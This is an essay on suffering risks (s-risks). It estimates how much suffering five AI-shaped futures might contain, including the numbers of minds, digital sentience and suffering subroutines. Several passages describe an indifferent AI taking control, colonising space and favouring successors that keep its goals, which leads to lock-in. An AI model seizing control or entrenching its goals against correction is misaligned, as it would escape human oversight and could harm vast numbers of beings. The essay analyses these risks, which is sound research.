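# How much suffering different AI-shaped futures would contain

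## What is compared and what counts as an s-risk

As far as anyone knows, suffering exists only on Earth. That could change if people or machines spread through space, because they could build vast numbers of new minds. Many of these might be digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Advanced artificial intelligence may determine who or what controls this expansion, and for how long. It is hard to say how much suffering would follow, even in cases that look simple.

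An AI that kills everyone might still go on to cause suffering. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) considers the stock example of a "paperclip maximizer", a powerful AI that turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. Tomasik argued that such an AI would need mines, factories and science, so it might experiment on sentient creatures and build large workforces of robots that could themselves be sentient. A humane civilisation would have better intentions but might create far more minds, and he expected humanity's descendants to favour minds close to their own, which are the most likely to suffer. He concluded that some paperclip maximizers would cause much more suffering than a friendly AI and that others might cause less.

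The comparison covers five futures. In the first, an indifferent AI takes control, with goals that give no weight, for or against, to anyone's suffering. In the second, cooperative human institutions stay in charge, meaning that different groups bargain, keep their agreements and can correct mistakes. The third is a near miss, in which the AI in control has goals that are close to human values but wrong in a way that matters. In the fourth, several powerful AIs with clashing goals fight or threaten one another, and in the fifth, cruel or fanatical people use AI to take and hold power.

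The comparison depends largely on alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Alignment can fail completely, which is the most likely way an indifferent AI would arise, or it can almost succeed. An AI can also be successfully aligned with the wrong people, such as a tyrant.

An AI could spread through space without having any goal that concerns space. More energy, matter and computing power help with almost any aim, whether that is proving theorems or making paperclips, and nearly all of the energy and matter lies beyond Earth. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, accordingly expected a rogue AI to colonise the galaxy. Similar reasoning applies to keeping a goal. An AI judges its plans by the goals it has now, as DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, explains, so it will generally favour successors with the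 same goals. The result could be lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the values or rulers in control any longer. (All this assumes an AI that makes long-range plans for an open-ended goal. An AI with modest or short-lived aims would have much less reason to expand.)

Nobody knows which of these futures will come, or how any of them would turn out, so the comparison has to be between expected amounts. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and summed:

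E = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃ + …

For illustration, suppose a future in which Earth carries on as it is today has a 10% chance and contains 1 unit of suffering. A spacefaring future that has gone badly wrong also has a 10% chance but contains a million units, and every other future contains none. The Earthbound future then adds 0.1 units to the expected total, and the bad spacefaring one adds 100,000. Eliminating all suffering from the Earthbound future would remove 0.1 units, while making the bad spacefaring future one percentage point less likely would remove 10,000. A rare outcome can therefore account for most of the total if it is large enough, and an error about its probability then affects the total far more than any error about typical outcomes.

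### Defining an s-risk

The concept of an s-risk grew out of work on existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 to include both human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Tomasik wrote the first version of his essay in December 2011. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credited him with essentially coining the new term, and complained that Bostrom's definition groups extinction with vast suffering. A conference talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), introduced the idea to newcomers. Most of this early work came from people who already gave priority to reducing suffering, and they took up the subject because such outcomes would be so bad, before anyone had shown them to be likely. Their arguments may still be sound, but people who search for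 ways the future could go terribly will find some whether or not they are probable.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose adverse outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than Earth has seen in its whole history. They placed the idea on a grid of Bostrom's, which sorts misfortunes by scope (how many they strike) and severity (how bad they are for each victim). One person's death is personal in scope and terminal in severity; extinction is global and terminal. In 2013 Bostrom included a further severity, "hellish", but gave no concrete outcomes for it. Sotala and Gloor supplied them:

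| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning ozone layer | Human extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death | Long torture, then death |

The hellish column makes sense only if some fates are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016), who surveyed hospital patients with severe illness. A majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that the patients made these judgements in advance, so they add that some people in countries with legal euthanasia do choose to die. This is decent support for the personal row, but it has no bearing on whether a whole civilisation could end up in such a condition.

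Sotala and Gloor then distinguish three kinds of outcome, which can overlap. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time experiences hellish suffering, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some time. A pan-generational net suffering outcome has the same imbalance across everyone who will ever live, so no later recovery makes up for it.

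Both "net" categories count how many people have mostly happy or mostly unhappy lives, and ignore how intense the happiness or suffering is. If a mostly happy life scores +1 and a mostly unhappy one scores −1, a population of sixty mildly unhappy people and forty ecstatic ones scores −20, while a population of ninety contented people and ten in agony scores +80. The second population may well contain more suffering, despite its better score.

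*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by cause instead. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching a goal produces a great deal of suffering, and whoever pursues the goal either doesn't care or won't give up efficiency to reduce it. Factory farming has this structure, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Worker programs that suffer while doing their jobs would fit this category, as would simulated people used in an AI's experiments. An agential s-risk involves an agent that intends to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred of an outgroup, a wish for revenge, or the need to back up a threat. A natural s-risk would come about without any powerful agent, for instance if wild animals on a great many planets suffered from hunger, disease and predators.

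Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying, since nobody has found signs of life elsewhere. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental. He also warns that his examples are informed guesses, and that most of the danger might come from scenarios nobody has thought of. The five futures do not match his categories one to one. An indifferent AI would mainly cause incidental suffering, but it could turn to deliberate harm if it had something to gain from threatening a rival. A cruel regime could run a suffering workforce as well as a torture chamber.

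### Is the bar too low?

The 2017 definition compares future suffering with suffering in Earth's past, and one objection is that almost any large future would count as an s-risk. Suppose an intergalactic civilisation uses 0.01% of its resources for nature simulations or very realistic games with sentient characters that suffer, and the rest for good lives. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 10²⁵ minds around a single star. If minds scale with resources, 0.01% of that is still 10²¹, compared with roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today. The term would then cover both this civilisation, which most people would call a triumph, and one devoted to torture.

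The Center on Long-Term Risk has since revised the definition, and the edited version of Althaus and Gloor's essay includes the change. S-risks are now risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. Only suffering that present choices could affect is included in that expectation, so suffering in unreachable regions of the universe doesn't count. Under this test, the 0.01% is an s-risk only if it makes up a sizeable share of all expected suffering. A 1% chance of a future that spends 10% of the same resources on equally miserable lives would add at least ten times as much to the expected total, which makes the simulations look minor by comparison.

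The revised wording also has a problem with nearly certain events. If an enormously harmful event is almost certain to happen, expected suffering already includes it, so its occurrence would barely raise that expectation. On one reading, its high likelihood would then keep it from counting as an s-risk, which is absurd. A better reading compares the event's contribution with total expected suffering, and a near-certain catastrophe easily passes that test.

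Even on the better reading, whether a scenario counts as an s-risk depends on what else one expects. A scenario could stop counting because of evidence that some worse catastrophe is more likely than people believed, even if nothing about the scenario itself had changed. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys a similar choice between defining an existential catastrophe by how things turn out and defining it by what it was reasonable to expect beforehand. The fixed 2017 threshold is easier to apply when ranking futures, but it is so low that all five futures could meet it, including the one run by cooperative human institutions.

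### Amount, balance and likelihood

How much suffering a future contains is a separate question from whether its happiness outweighs that suffering, and from how likely the worst case is. People often confuse these questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives an example in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The amount of suffering makes this an s-risk, but Althaus and Gloor do not count it as an existential risk, since happy beings still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one. Similarly, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a personal judgement that explicitly leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still be glad to see humanity spread.

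Moral views matter when happiness is weighed against suffering. A future with an astronomically large population, in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly, is an s-risk by the 2017 definition. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness. If one suffering life cancels one happy life, every hundred people contribute +98, and the future is very good. If one suffering life cancels more than 99 happy ones, the total is negative. Whether the future is good overall therefore depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness that can make up for a given amount of suffering. Experiments cannot supply this rate, because it expresses a person's values.

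A downside-focused view is one that in practice gives priority to preventing bad outcomes over creating good ones, and an upside-focused view has the opposite priority. There are several routes to a downside-focused position:

- Some people hold that no quantity of happiness can make up for suffering at the level of torture, so the 99% cannot redeem the 1%.
- Others accept what DiGiovanni calls the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. In judging whether to bring the population about, they would then count only the 1% as a reason either way.
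- Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and a strong enough version puts the 1% first.

The words "in practice" matter because beliefs about the facts, as well as values, can make a view downside-focused. A classical utilitarian would also focus on preventing the worst outcomes if they believed that the future would be mostly bad and that efforts to make it good would almost certainly fail.

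Downside-focused views also differ in strength. A weak one ranks the 99%/1% future about equal to Earth continuing as it is, and a strong one ranks it clearly lower. Classical utilitarians and people who hold any of these views would welcome a way to rescue the 1% without affecting anyone else, but they disagree about whether it would be better if the whole population never existed. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together because a measure that reduces one of these risks may increase another.

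DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks to be much less likely than human extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that every scenario anyone can describe may be highly unlikely while the chance that at least one s-risk occurs is not negligible. For example, ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance that at least one happens. But the scenarios in this literature are not independent, because most of them require both space colonisation and digital minds that can suffer. They would tend to occur together or not at all, which lowers the chance that at least one happens. Any figure such as 2% would also be a guess.

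The two claims are compatible, since a future can meet the 2017 threshold and still contain far less suffering than the worst case. Even an improbable worst case could add more to expected suffering than a typical spacefaring future. If its probability were one in a thousand, it would do so if it contained more than a thousand times as much suffering.

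## How to estimate an amount of future suffering

The amount of suffering in a possible future can be written as a product of four terms:

S = M × s × r × i

M is the number of mind-years the future's resources could support if they ran only human-like minds. A mind-year is one year of experience for one mind. The sentient share, s, is the fraction of those resources that actually runs sentient minds. The suffering rate, r, is the fraction of sentient experience that is severe suffering. Intensity, i, is how bad that suffering is relative to a benchmark, such as a year of severe human pain.

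Suppose computers around one star could run 10²⁵ minds for a year. If 1% of the computing goes to sentient minds, which spend 0.1% of their time in suffering as bad as the benchmark, the result is 10²⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 1, or 10²⁰ years of severe suffering in one calendar year. The first input has some basis in physics, but the other three are invented for the example. Some people object to multiplying such uncertain numbers at all.

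### How many minds a future could hold

Sotala and Gloor take their figure of 10²⁵ minds per star from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom started with an estimate that a star with a planet-sized computer around it could supply 10⁴² operations per second, then divided it by the roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second he estimated for a human brain. The result is the number of minds running at the same time, so each year adds 10²⁵ mind-years.

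The Sun's energy output provides a rough check on Bostrom's figure. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and a human brain runs on about 20, so the Sun could power about 2 × 10²⁵ brains. Bostrom's figure therefore implies hardware that uses about 40 watts per mind, twice as much as a brain. No existing computer could simulate a human brain on that little power, but nothing in physics suggests that brains are as efficient as a mind can get.

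*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates that the Solar System could support 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches Earth, so the paper multiplies a population of 11 billion by that factor. It also estimates that just 1% of the Sun's output could support about 10²³ digital minds, several thousand times as many.

Beyond the Solar System, the expansion of space limits how far anything from Earth can travel, because distant galaxies recede faster and faster. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that anything leaving Earth now, even a signal, can reach at most 16.5 billion light years in any direction. That region, which he called the affectable universe, holds less than 5% of the galaxies we can see, and it shrinks with time. His calculation assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion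 keeps accelerating.

Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, so they can reach fewer galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. Sotala and Gloor cite this work for "tens of millions of galaxies", which is lower than the estimate for even the slowest probes. The fastest probes could travel 4.09 billion parsecs, or about 13 billion light years. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives this distance in megaparsecs instead of gigaparsecs, which makes it a thousand times too small. Newberry's upper limit of 20 billion galaxies is higher partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies.

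In their plan, machines would spend 31 years taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors, with each batch powering the work on the next. The swarm would then need about six hours to power the launch of two fusion-driven probes to every galaxy within range, if each probe delivered a 30-gram self-copying machine. With a 500-tonne machine, the launch would take 11,400 years, which is still brief on a cosmic scale. Nobody has built any of this, but the design doesn't need a human crew, so an AI could use it as easily as a human civilisation could.

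To turn a number of minds into mind-years, one also has to assume how long they last. Newberry took 2.5 billion years for a civilisation confined to the Solar System, halfway between a million years and the roughly five billion the Sun has left. For one that spreads across the galaxy he took 2.5 trillion. His totals for digital minds are:

| Region | Minds at one time | Lives in total |
|---|---|---|
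| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

A life here is a mind that runs for a century, so the number of mind-years is a hundred times larger.

Newberry describes his report as a working draft that probably contains errors, and it does contain some. For biological people in the Milky Way, he multiplied 2 × 10¹⁹ by at least 10¹¹ stars and wrote 10²⁵ instead of at least 2 × 10³⁰. For biological people in the Solar System and the Milky Way, the durations in his summary table are about four times those in his text. He also estimated the total for a sceptic who gives the settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and rules out settlement beyond it. His model returned 10²⁸ lives, but multiplying his central figures gives only about 10²³. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since a few enormous values can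 pull the average of a simulation far above its typical result, but it means that someone could get either number from the same assumptions.

Errors of this size matter a great deal for an absolute total and much less for a comparison. Dividing the suffering in future A by the suffering in future B gives

S_A / S_B = (M_A / M_B) × (s_A / s_B) × (r_A / r_B) × (i_A / i_B)

If an indifferent AI and a human civilisation would settle the same galaxies for the same length of time, the ratio of their capacities is 1, whether a star supports 10²³ minds or 10²⁵. Capacity affects the ranking only when one future spreads further or lasts longer, but it can then outweigh every other factor. For example, a civilisation that stayed in the Solar System would need about 10¹¹ times as much suffering per star as an AI that filled the Milky Way to contain the same total.

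### The s-risk threshold in numbers

Under the 2017 definition, an s-risk must involve far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Nobody has measured that suffering, but its total duration cannot exceed the combined time that all creatures on Earth have lived.

The ceiling for humans is fairly easy to work out. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of births at about 117 billion. At 35 years each, that comes to about 4 trillion life-years. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, added up life-years period by period and got 3.7 trillion. They rejected the Bureau's assumption that people lived about ten years on average for most of human history, because the average in hunter-gatherer societies is over thirty. Using the Bureau's assumption would reduce their total to 2.5 trillion, which is a small change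 for this estimate.

One star's 10²⁵ digital minds would together live through 3.7 trillion years, the total of all human life so far, in about twelve millionths of a second. They could live through that total in one year using less than a trillionth of their capacity. Newberry's 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people would live through it in about six seconds.

But the definition covers all suffering on Earth, and most of the creatures that have lived here were not human. Including them requires a moral weight, which is how much a year of an animal's experience counts compared with a year of a human's. The weight can reflect both doubt about whether the animal is sentient and a guess about how strongly it feels. No census of wild animals through time exists, so we assume that 10¹⁹ of them, nearly all insects and other small creatures, were alive at any moment over the past 500 million years. Together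 they would have lived 5 × 10²⁷ years. The table shows how long it would take to match that total with one star's 10²⁵ minds, and with the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ digital minds that Newberry thought 1% of Earth's sunlight could support.

| Weight of one animal-year | Human-equivalent years | One star | Earth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (humans only) | 4 × 10¹² | 12 millionths of a second | 10 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4 hours | 36 million years |
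| 1/1,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 6 months | 36 billion years |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 500 years | 36 trillion years |

These times depend on two extreme assumptions. The first is that every moment of life on Earth was severe suffering, which sets the threshold far too high and makes the times too long. The second is that the new minds would do nothing but suffer, which makes them too short. If the new minds suffered severely for only a millionth of the time and the threshold stayed the same, a single star would take about 500,000 years to pass it at a weight of one thousandth, far less than the billions of years the Sun has left.

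So the threshold is very low for any future that spreads through space, whatever weight animals get. For a future confined to Earth, whether suffering could pass the threshold depends on that weight. A large digital workforce could pass it within days if only human suffering counts, but if insects count for a thousandth as much as people, the same workforce would not pass it within the Sun's remaining lifetime, even in constant agony.

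### Whether digital minds would be sentient

Almost all of this capacity is digital, and digital minds might feel nothing. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) distinguishes consciousness, the capacity for any subjective experience, from sentience. Some theorists think a being could be conscious without being sentient. For instance, a machine might see the color red without minding anything that happened to it, so it could not suffer.

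Philosophers disagree about whether machines can have experiences. Some accept substrate neutrality, the view that what a mind is made of doesn't matter, so silicon could support consciousness as well as living cells do. Biological essentialists think only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs metabolism or particular proteins in nerve cells. Fernandez and colleagues lean towards substrate neutrality, though they think the AI systems of 2024 were probably not conscious.

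In a well-known argument for neutrality, a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The patient keeps talking and acting as before. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the patient sincerely reported that nothing had changed, which is hard to believe. Essentialists can answer that a computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything, and a model of a brain may likewise feel nothing. They can also deny that the chips copy everything relevant, since metabolism itself may matter and the chips reproduce only the signals. The dispute is about whether experience depends on the pattern of activity in a brain or on the physical process that carries it, and no experiment has settled that so far.

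Progress in AI doesn't settle whether machines will feel anything, either. Newberry cited surveys in which most machine-learning experts expected AI to match humans at nearly all work, and took this as a reason to give digital persons a non-negligible probability. He conceded that digital persons are less likely than AI with those abilities. But the experts were forecasting what machines would be able to do, and someone certain that AI would outperform people at every job could still think it would feel nothing.

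The sentient share combines two uncertainties that are better kept apart: whether digital sentience is possible, and how much of a future's computing would run sentient minds if it is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that digital sentience is possible, and that 1% of computing would then run sentient minds. The expected share is 0.3%, but the actual share would be either zero or 1%.

The first uncertainty, whether programs can be sentient, is the same for every future in the comparison because it depends on how minds work rather than on who is in charge. It raises or lowers the estimates of digital suffering together, without changing how the futures rank on it. The second, what share of programs would be sentient, does depend on who is in charge. Most software has little in common with a mind, and an AI might run factories and laboratories on programs that feel nothing even if sentient programs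 are possible. A society that favored whole-brain emulations, which are programs that copy the workings of a particular brain, would have a much higher share of sentient programs.

If digital sentience is impossible, the ranking could be very different. All the suffering would be in living creatures, so the futures with the most people and animals could contain the most suffering. An AI that had no use for living things could fill the galaxy with machinery without causing any suffering beyond what it caused on Earth.

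People's beliefs about whether machines are conscious also matter. Fernandez and colleagues describe four possibilities, based on whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society thinks it is. They judge the worst to be a society that wrongly believes its machines feel nothing, since it could cause suffering on an enormous scale without noticing. They rank the opposite mistake second, because caring for machines that feel nothing could leave people and animals worse off. Such beliefs affect the suffering rate more than the sentient share. They matter only if someone in control would act on them, and an indifferent AI might not, even if it knew its workers were in pain.

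### How much of that experience would be suffering

Human history is the obvious place to look for a suffering rate, and it gives very little to go on. Fabiano and Clare estimated how much time people have spent in various activities and conditions. Women have spent between 137 million and 659 million years in labour, or 0.004% to 0.018% of all human life-years. People have spent nearly a quarter of all human life-years in slavery. (Fabiano and Clare print this as 850 million years, but a quarter of 3.7 trillion is about 900 billion, so they must have meant billion.)

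Neither figure is a suffering rate, because childbirth is only one cause of severe pain and enslaved people suffered to very different degrees. The figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and one could easily defend a rate anywhere between them or outside them.

Even the lowest of these rates gives a huge total at the scale of a star. If 10²⁵ sentient minds spent 0.004% of their time in severe pain, together they would experience 4 × 10²⁰ years of it every year, about a hundred million times the years all humans have ever lived. To keep one star's yearly suffering below the human ceiling, a civilisation would have to cut the fraction of time spent in severe pain to about 10⁻¹³.

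We also have little reason to expect future rates to resemble past ones. Pain evolved because it keeps animals away from injury, and animals cannot switch it off when it stops being useful. Designers could give a digital mind some other warning signal, or stop the pain once the mind had registered the warning. They could also leave the pain in because removing it was too much trouble, or add more because they wanted the mind to suffer. The rate could be anywhere from zero to one, and it probably depends more on who is in control than the other three terms do.

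### How bad the suffering could be

A pain that a patient rates 8 out of 10 is worse than one they rate 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The usual scale only ranks pains, and the formula requires a measure of how much worse one is than another. One way to estimate this is to ask people what trades they would make. Someone who would accept a thousand hours of mild headache to avoid one hour of the worst pain they know is in effect treating that pain as at least a thousand times as intense. These answers are weak evidence because they vary from person to person and rely on memories of pain, but many people would make a trade of roughly that kind.

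If intensity varies so widely, the worst moments account for most of the total. For example, if 1% of painful hours are a thousand times as intense as the rest, that 1% makes up about 91% of all the suffering. An estimate that multiplied hours of pain by the intensity of a typical pain would miss most of it. Some people go further, as Sotala and Gloor note, and hold that no number of minor pains could add up to an instant of torture. They couldn't put all pains on a single scale of intensity, and would need to count the worst kind of suffering separately.

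Machines might also be capable of worse suffering than any human is. Beckers, in *AAAI*, argues that people who believe in superintelligence have little choice but to accept this. Their belief, he says, rests on two assumptions: that an AI can have measurable human mental properties, and that it can have any such property to a degree far beyond the human level. If suffering is such a property, as intelligence is, then an AI could "supersuffer". Beckers considers the assumptions controversial and wants to show what follows from them. He also argues that we have no theory of intelligence that would justify treating it as the only property that can be scaled up in this way.

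His answer is weak, because the lack of a reason to rule out supersuffering isn't evidence that it is possible. There are also reasons to treat capability and suffering differently. Developers work hard to make AI more capable and can test whether they have succeeded, but hardly anyone wants to make it suffer more. Suffering might also have an upper limit, just as a nerve has a maximum rate of firing. Supersuffering is therefore a possibility to consider when choosing i, but there is no obvious number to give it.

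Carl Shulman asked in 2012 whether a given amount of energy could produce as much happiness as suffering. For animals, there is an evolutionary reason to doubt it. An injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within seconds, while no single meal or mating improves them by nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more extreme than any pleasure. A mind designed from scratch wouldn't have to inherit this imbalance, though an emulation of a human brain probably would. For designed minds, it seems reasonable to start by guessing that the same energy could produce as much happiness as suffering.

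The relative energy needed to produce happiness and suffering matters most when someone sets out to produce either for its own sake. If both take the same energy per unit, a civilisation that devotes 1% of its resources to happiness creates as much happiness as a sadist using the same amount of resources creates suffering. If suffering takes a tenth of the energy, the sadist creates ten times as much suffering as the civilisation creates happiness. How much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering is a separate moral question that energy requirements would not settle.

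It is easy to count a mind's speed twice. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through more than eleven days in each second, and Beckers quotes a principle from Bostrom and Yudkowsky that where duration matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". An experiment that went wrong for a minute could put such a mind through almost two years of pain. But running a mind a million times faster also takes about a million times as much computing. A star that supports 10²⁵ minds at human speed would support only 10¹⁹ of these, and the number of subjective years would be the same. As long as M is in subjective years, speed adds nothing further to the total, though it does increase how much suffering can take place before anyone notices and steps in.

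The size of a mind raises a similar problem, but this one cancels out only under some assumptions. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's about a million, so the computing needed for one human-sized mind might run about 86,000 bee-sized ones. If moral weight were proportional to the number of neurons, dividing the computing this way wouldn't change the total suffering. If each bee-sized mind had one thousandth the weight of a human-sized one, as small animals do in the threshold table, the same computing could hold 86 times as much suffering. If every sentient mind counted equally, it could hold 86,000 times as much.

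## A future run by an AI indifferent to suffering

An indifferent AI would cause suffering mainly as a side effect of pursuing its goal. As it spread through space to gather resources, it would build workers and run experiments, and some of the workers or the creatures in the experiments might be able to suffer.

Tomasik describes a possible workforce in which robots of many shapes and sizes do the physical jobs, virtual scientists study physics, chemistry and computer hardware, and digital engineers plan the settlement of the Solar System. People tend to assume that automated work burdens no one. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", and Tomasik answers that machines would still have to make all the later ones. He expects machines at least as intelligent as people to have rich inner lives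 while they work, though others think they would have none.

### Workers that can suffer

A suffering subroutine is a worker, subagent or internal process of a larger system that can suffer while doing its job. Sotala and Gloor argue that an AI might create them because pain could be the simplest way to guide behaviour. Something like pain occurs in a wide variety of animals, and a committee of the U.S. National Research Council concluded that people should consider at least all vertebrates capable of it. If evolution produced pain because it works, a designer interested only in results might use it too. Humans also evolved empathy, which gives them some reason to reduce the pain of others. A single AI in control of everything might lack empathy, since it would have no partners to get along with and, as Tomasik adds, no children to raise.

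The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks. Vertebrates probably inherited pain from a common ancestor, so the thousands of species that feel pain aren't independent examples of it evolving. Evolution also had to modify existing nervous systems, while an engineer can start from scratch. Pain may have been the simplest solution available to evolution and still be a poor choice for an engineer.

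Tomasik thinks a robot working in unfamiliar places might need something like stress or fear. It would have to notice when things were going wrong and change what it was doing, which animals do partly through emotion. The robot's fears would differ from an animal's, because it would go into danger without hesitation if that served the AI, and the AI could switch off its sense of physical pain before a battle. Tomasik suggests that being decapitated might still distress the robot, because it could no longer do its job.

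Suffering may also have something to do with learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a measure of how happy such a program is at a given moment:

happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

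Here r is the reward it just received, V(old) is the total future reward it expected beforehand, and V(new) is what it expects from now on. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a program expected 10 units, then received 1 unit and learned something that cut its estimate of the future to 5. If γ is 0.9, its happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −4.5. It is unhappy despite the reward, like the paper's airline passenger who gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed.

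Some writers on s-risks cite this paper when they suggest that suffering is related to powerful ways of learning. On that view, an AI that built capable learners would be creating minds that suffer whenever things turn out worse than expected. The paper gives this only limited support. Daswani and Leike set consciousness aside, so their formula also applies to a program that feels nothing. They tested the measure on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people made gambles and reported how happy they felt. The measure's average correlation with the reports was 0.56, slightly below the 0.59 of a model that added up rewards, and they called the result inconclusive.

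Their mathematics also gives some reason to expect experienced workers to suffer less. They proved that a program with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. If the world also contains no chance, the program's happiness is zero at every step. By this measure, a worker that had learned everything about a predictable factory would be neither happy nor unhappy. A program that has learned the best way to act but has to act differently has an expected happiness of zero or lower. An AI that kept overriding its workers' judgement could put them in that position.

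Daswani and Leike also point out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the learning problem unchanged. A designer could train a worker on penalties from −1 to 0 or on prizes from 0 to 1 and get the same behaviour, at least if the worker can't end the task early. Sotala and Gloor mention a related proposal by the philosopher David Pearce for minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would respond to more or less pleasure and never to pain. If such minds worked as well as minds that feel pain, an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer either kind.

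Sotala and Gloor give one reason why useful workers might tend to be miserable. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested in 1998 that negative emotions prompt specific responses while positive ones encourage open-ended activity. Fear makes an animal flee, and disgust makes it get rid of something. Joy makes it play, which over time builds skills, strength and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed, and wanted to stay in control, would have little use for workers that made friends or gathered their own resources. It might keep the emotions that produce specific responses to trouble and leave out the others. Its workers could then have plenty of negative emotions and hardly any positive ones.

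But fixed responses are also the easiest behaviour to produce without any feeling. People pull their hand back from a hot stove before they feel pain, and a thermostat responds to cold without feeling anything. If fear is useful because it triggers one particular action, a designer could make the same trigger produce that action without the fear. In animals, pain also holds attention and leaves lasting memories. Workers in unpredictable surroundings might need something that did the same, though nobody knows whether it would have to hurt. Fredrickson's theory is therefore a better guide to which emotions workers would have, if they had any, than to how many workers would have them.

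### Why an efficient AI might do without consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in Nautilus in 2016 that the most intelligent systems may not be conscious at all. Only a small part of human mental processing is conscious, and people rely on that part mostly for new tasks that need attention. An experienced driver on a familiar road, for example, barely thinks about driving. A superintelligence with expert knowledge of every field would handle all its tasks this way, so it could save effort by getting rid of consciousness. Schneider also suspects that machine consciousness may require deliberate engineering, because the properties that make a system clever may not be the ones that make it conscious. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no motive to do that engineering.

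One problem with the driving comparison is that the experienced driver is still conscious, even if they are thinking about dinner. Habits show which parts of a human brain's work reach awareness, but a mind with a different design might divide conscious from unconscious work differently. Removing consciousness would also save no resources if it came automatically with certain kinds of thinking. And an AI would never run out of new tasks, because however much it knew, there would still be unproved theorems and unexplored planets. Tomasik also objects to Schneider's idea that searching a vast database would be unconscious, since a conscious human brain calls on many regions to answer a question.

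He agrees with her about factories, though. Setting up a paperclip factory on a new planet would take general, adaptive intelligence, but simple machines could then run it by repeating a fixed set of steps. There would be few accidents, and no hunger, predators or quarrels. A few intelligent supervisors could deal with surprises. If the AI could make its product with very simple nanotechnology, it might not need anything we would recognise as a factory.

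Copying would reduce the need for conscious effort still further. Every human driver has to learn separately, but an AI could train one worker and then copy it. If the training took a thousand hours of conscious effort and the copies then worked without awareness for a trillion hours, conscious effort would make up a billionth of the total. *Losing the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes any consciousness left in such a future as "likely to be rare". It accepts that some very deep kind of thinking might be conscious in its most efficient form, but questions whether an AI that wanted tiny titanium cubes would need to use most of its matter for such thinking.

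Even if only a tiny share of an AI's computing power ran conscious minds, there could still be an enormous number of them. Tomasik expects a paperclip maximizer to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science, technology and strategy, including plans for a possible alien invasion. Bostrom estimates that one planet-sized computer could run 10²⁵ human-like minds. Suppose the Milky Way had 10¹¹ such computers and only one ran sentient minds. If those minds spent 0.1% of their time in severe suffering, they would together experience 10²² years of it every year, over two billion times the total years all humans have ever lived.

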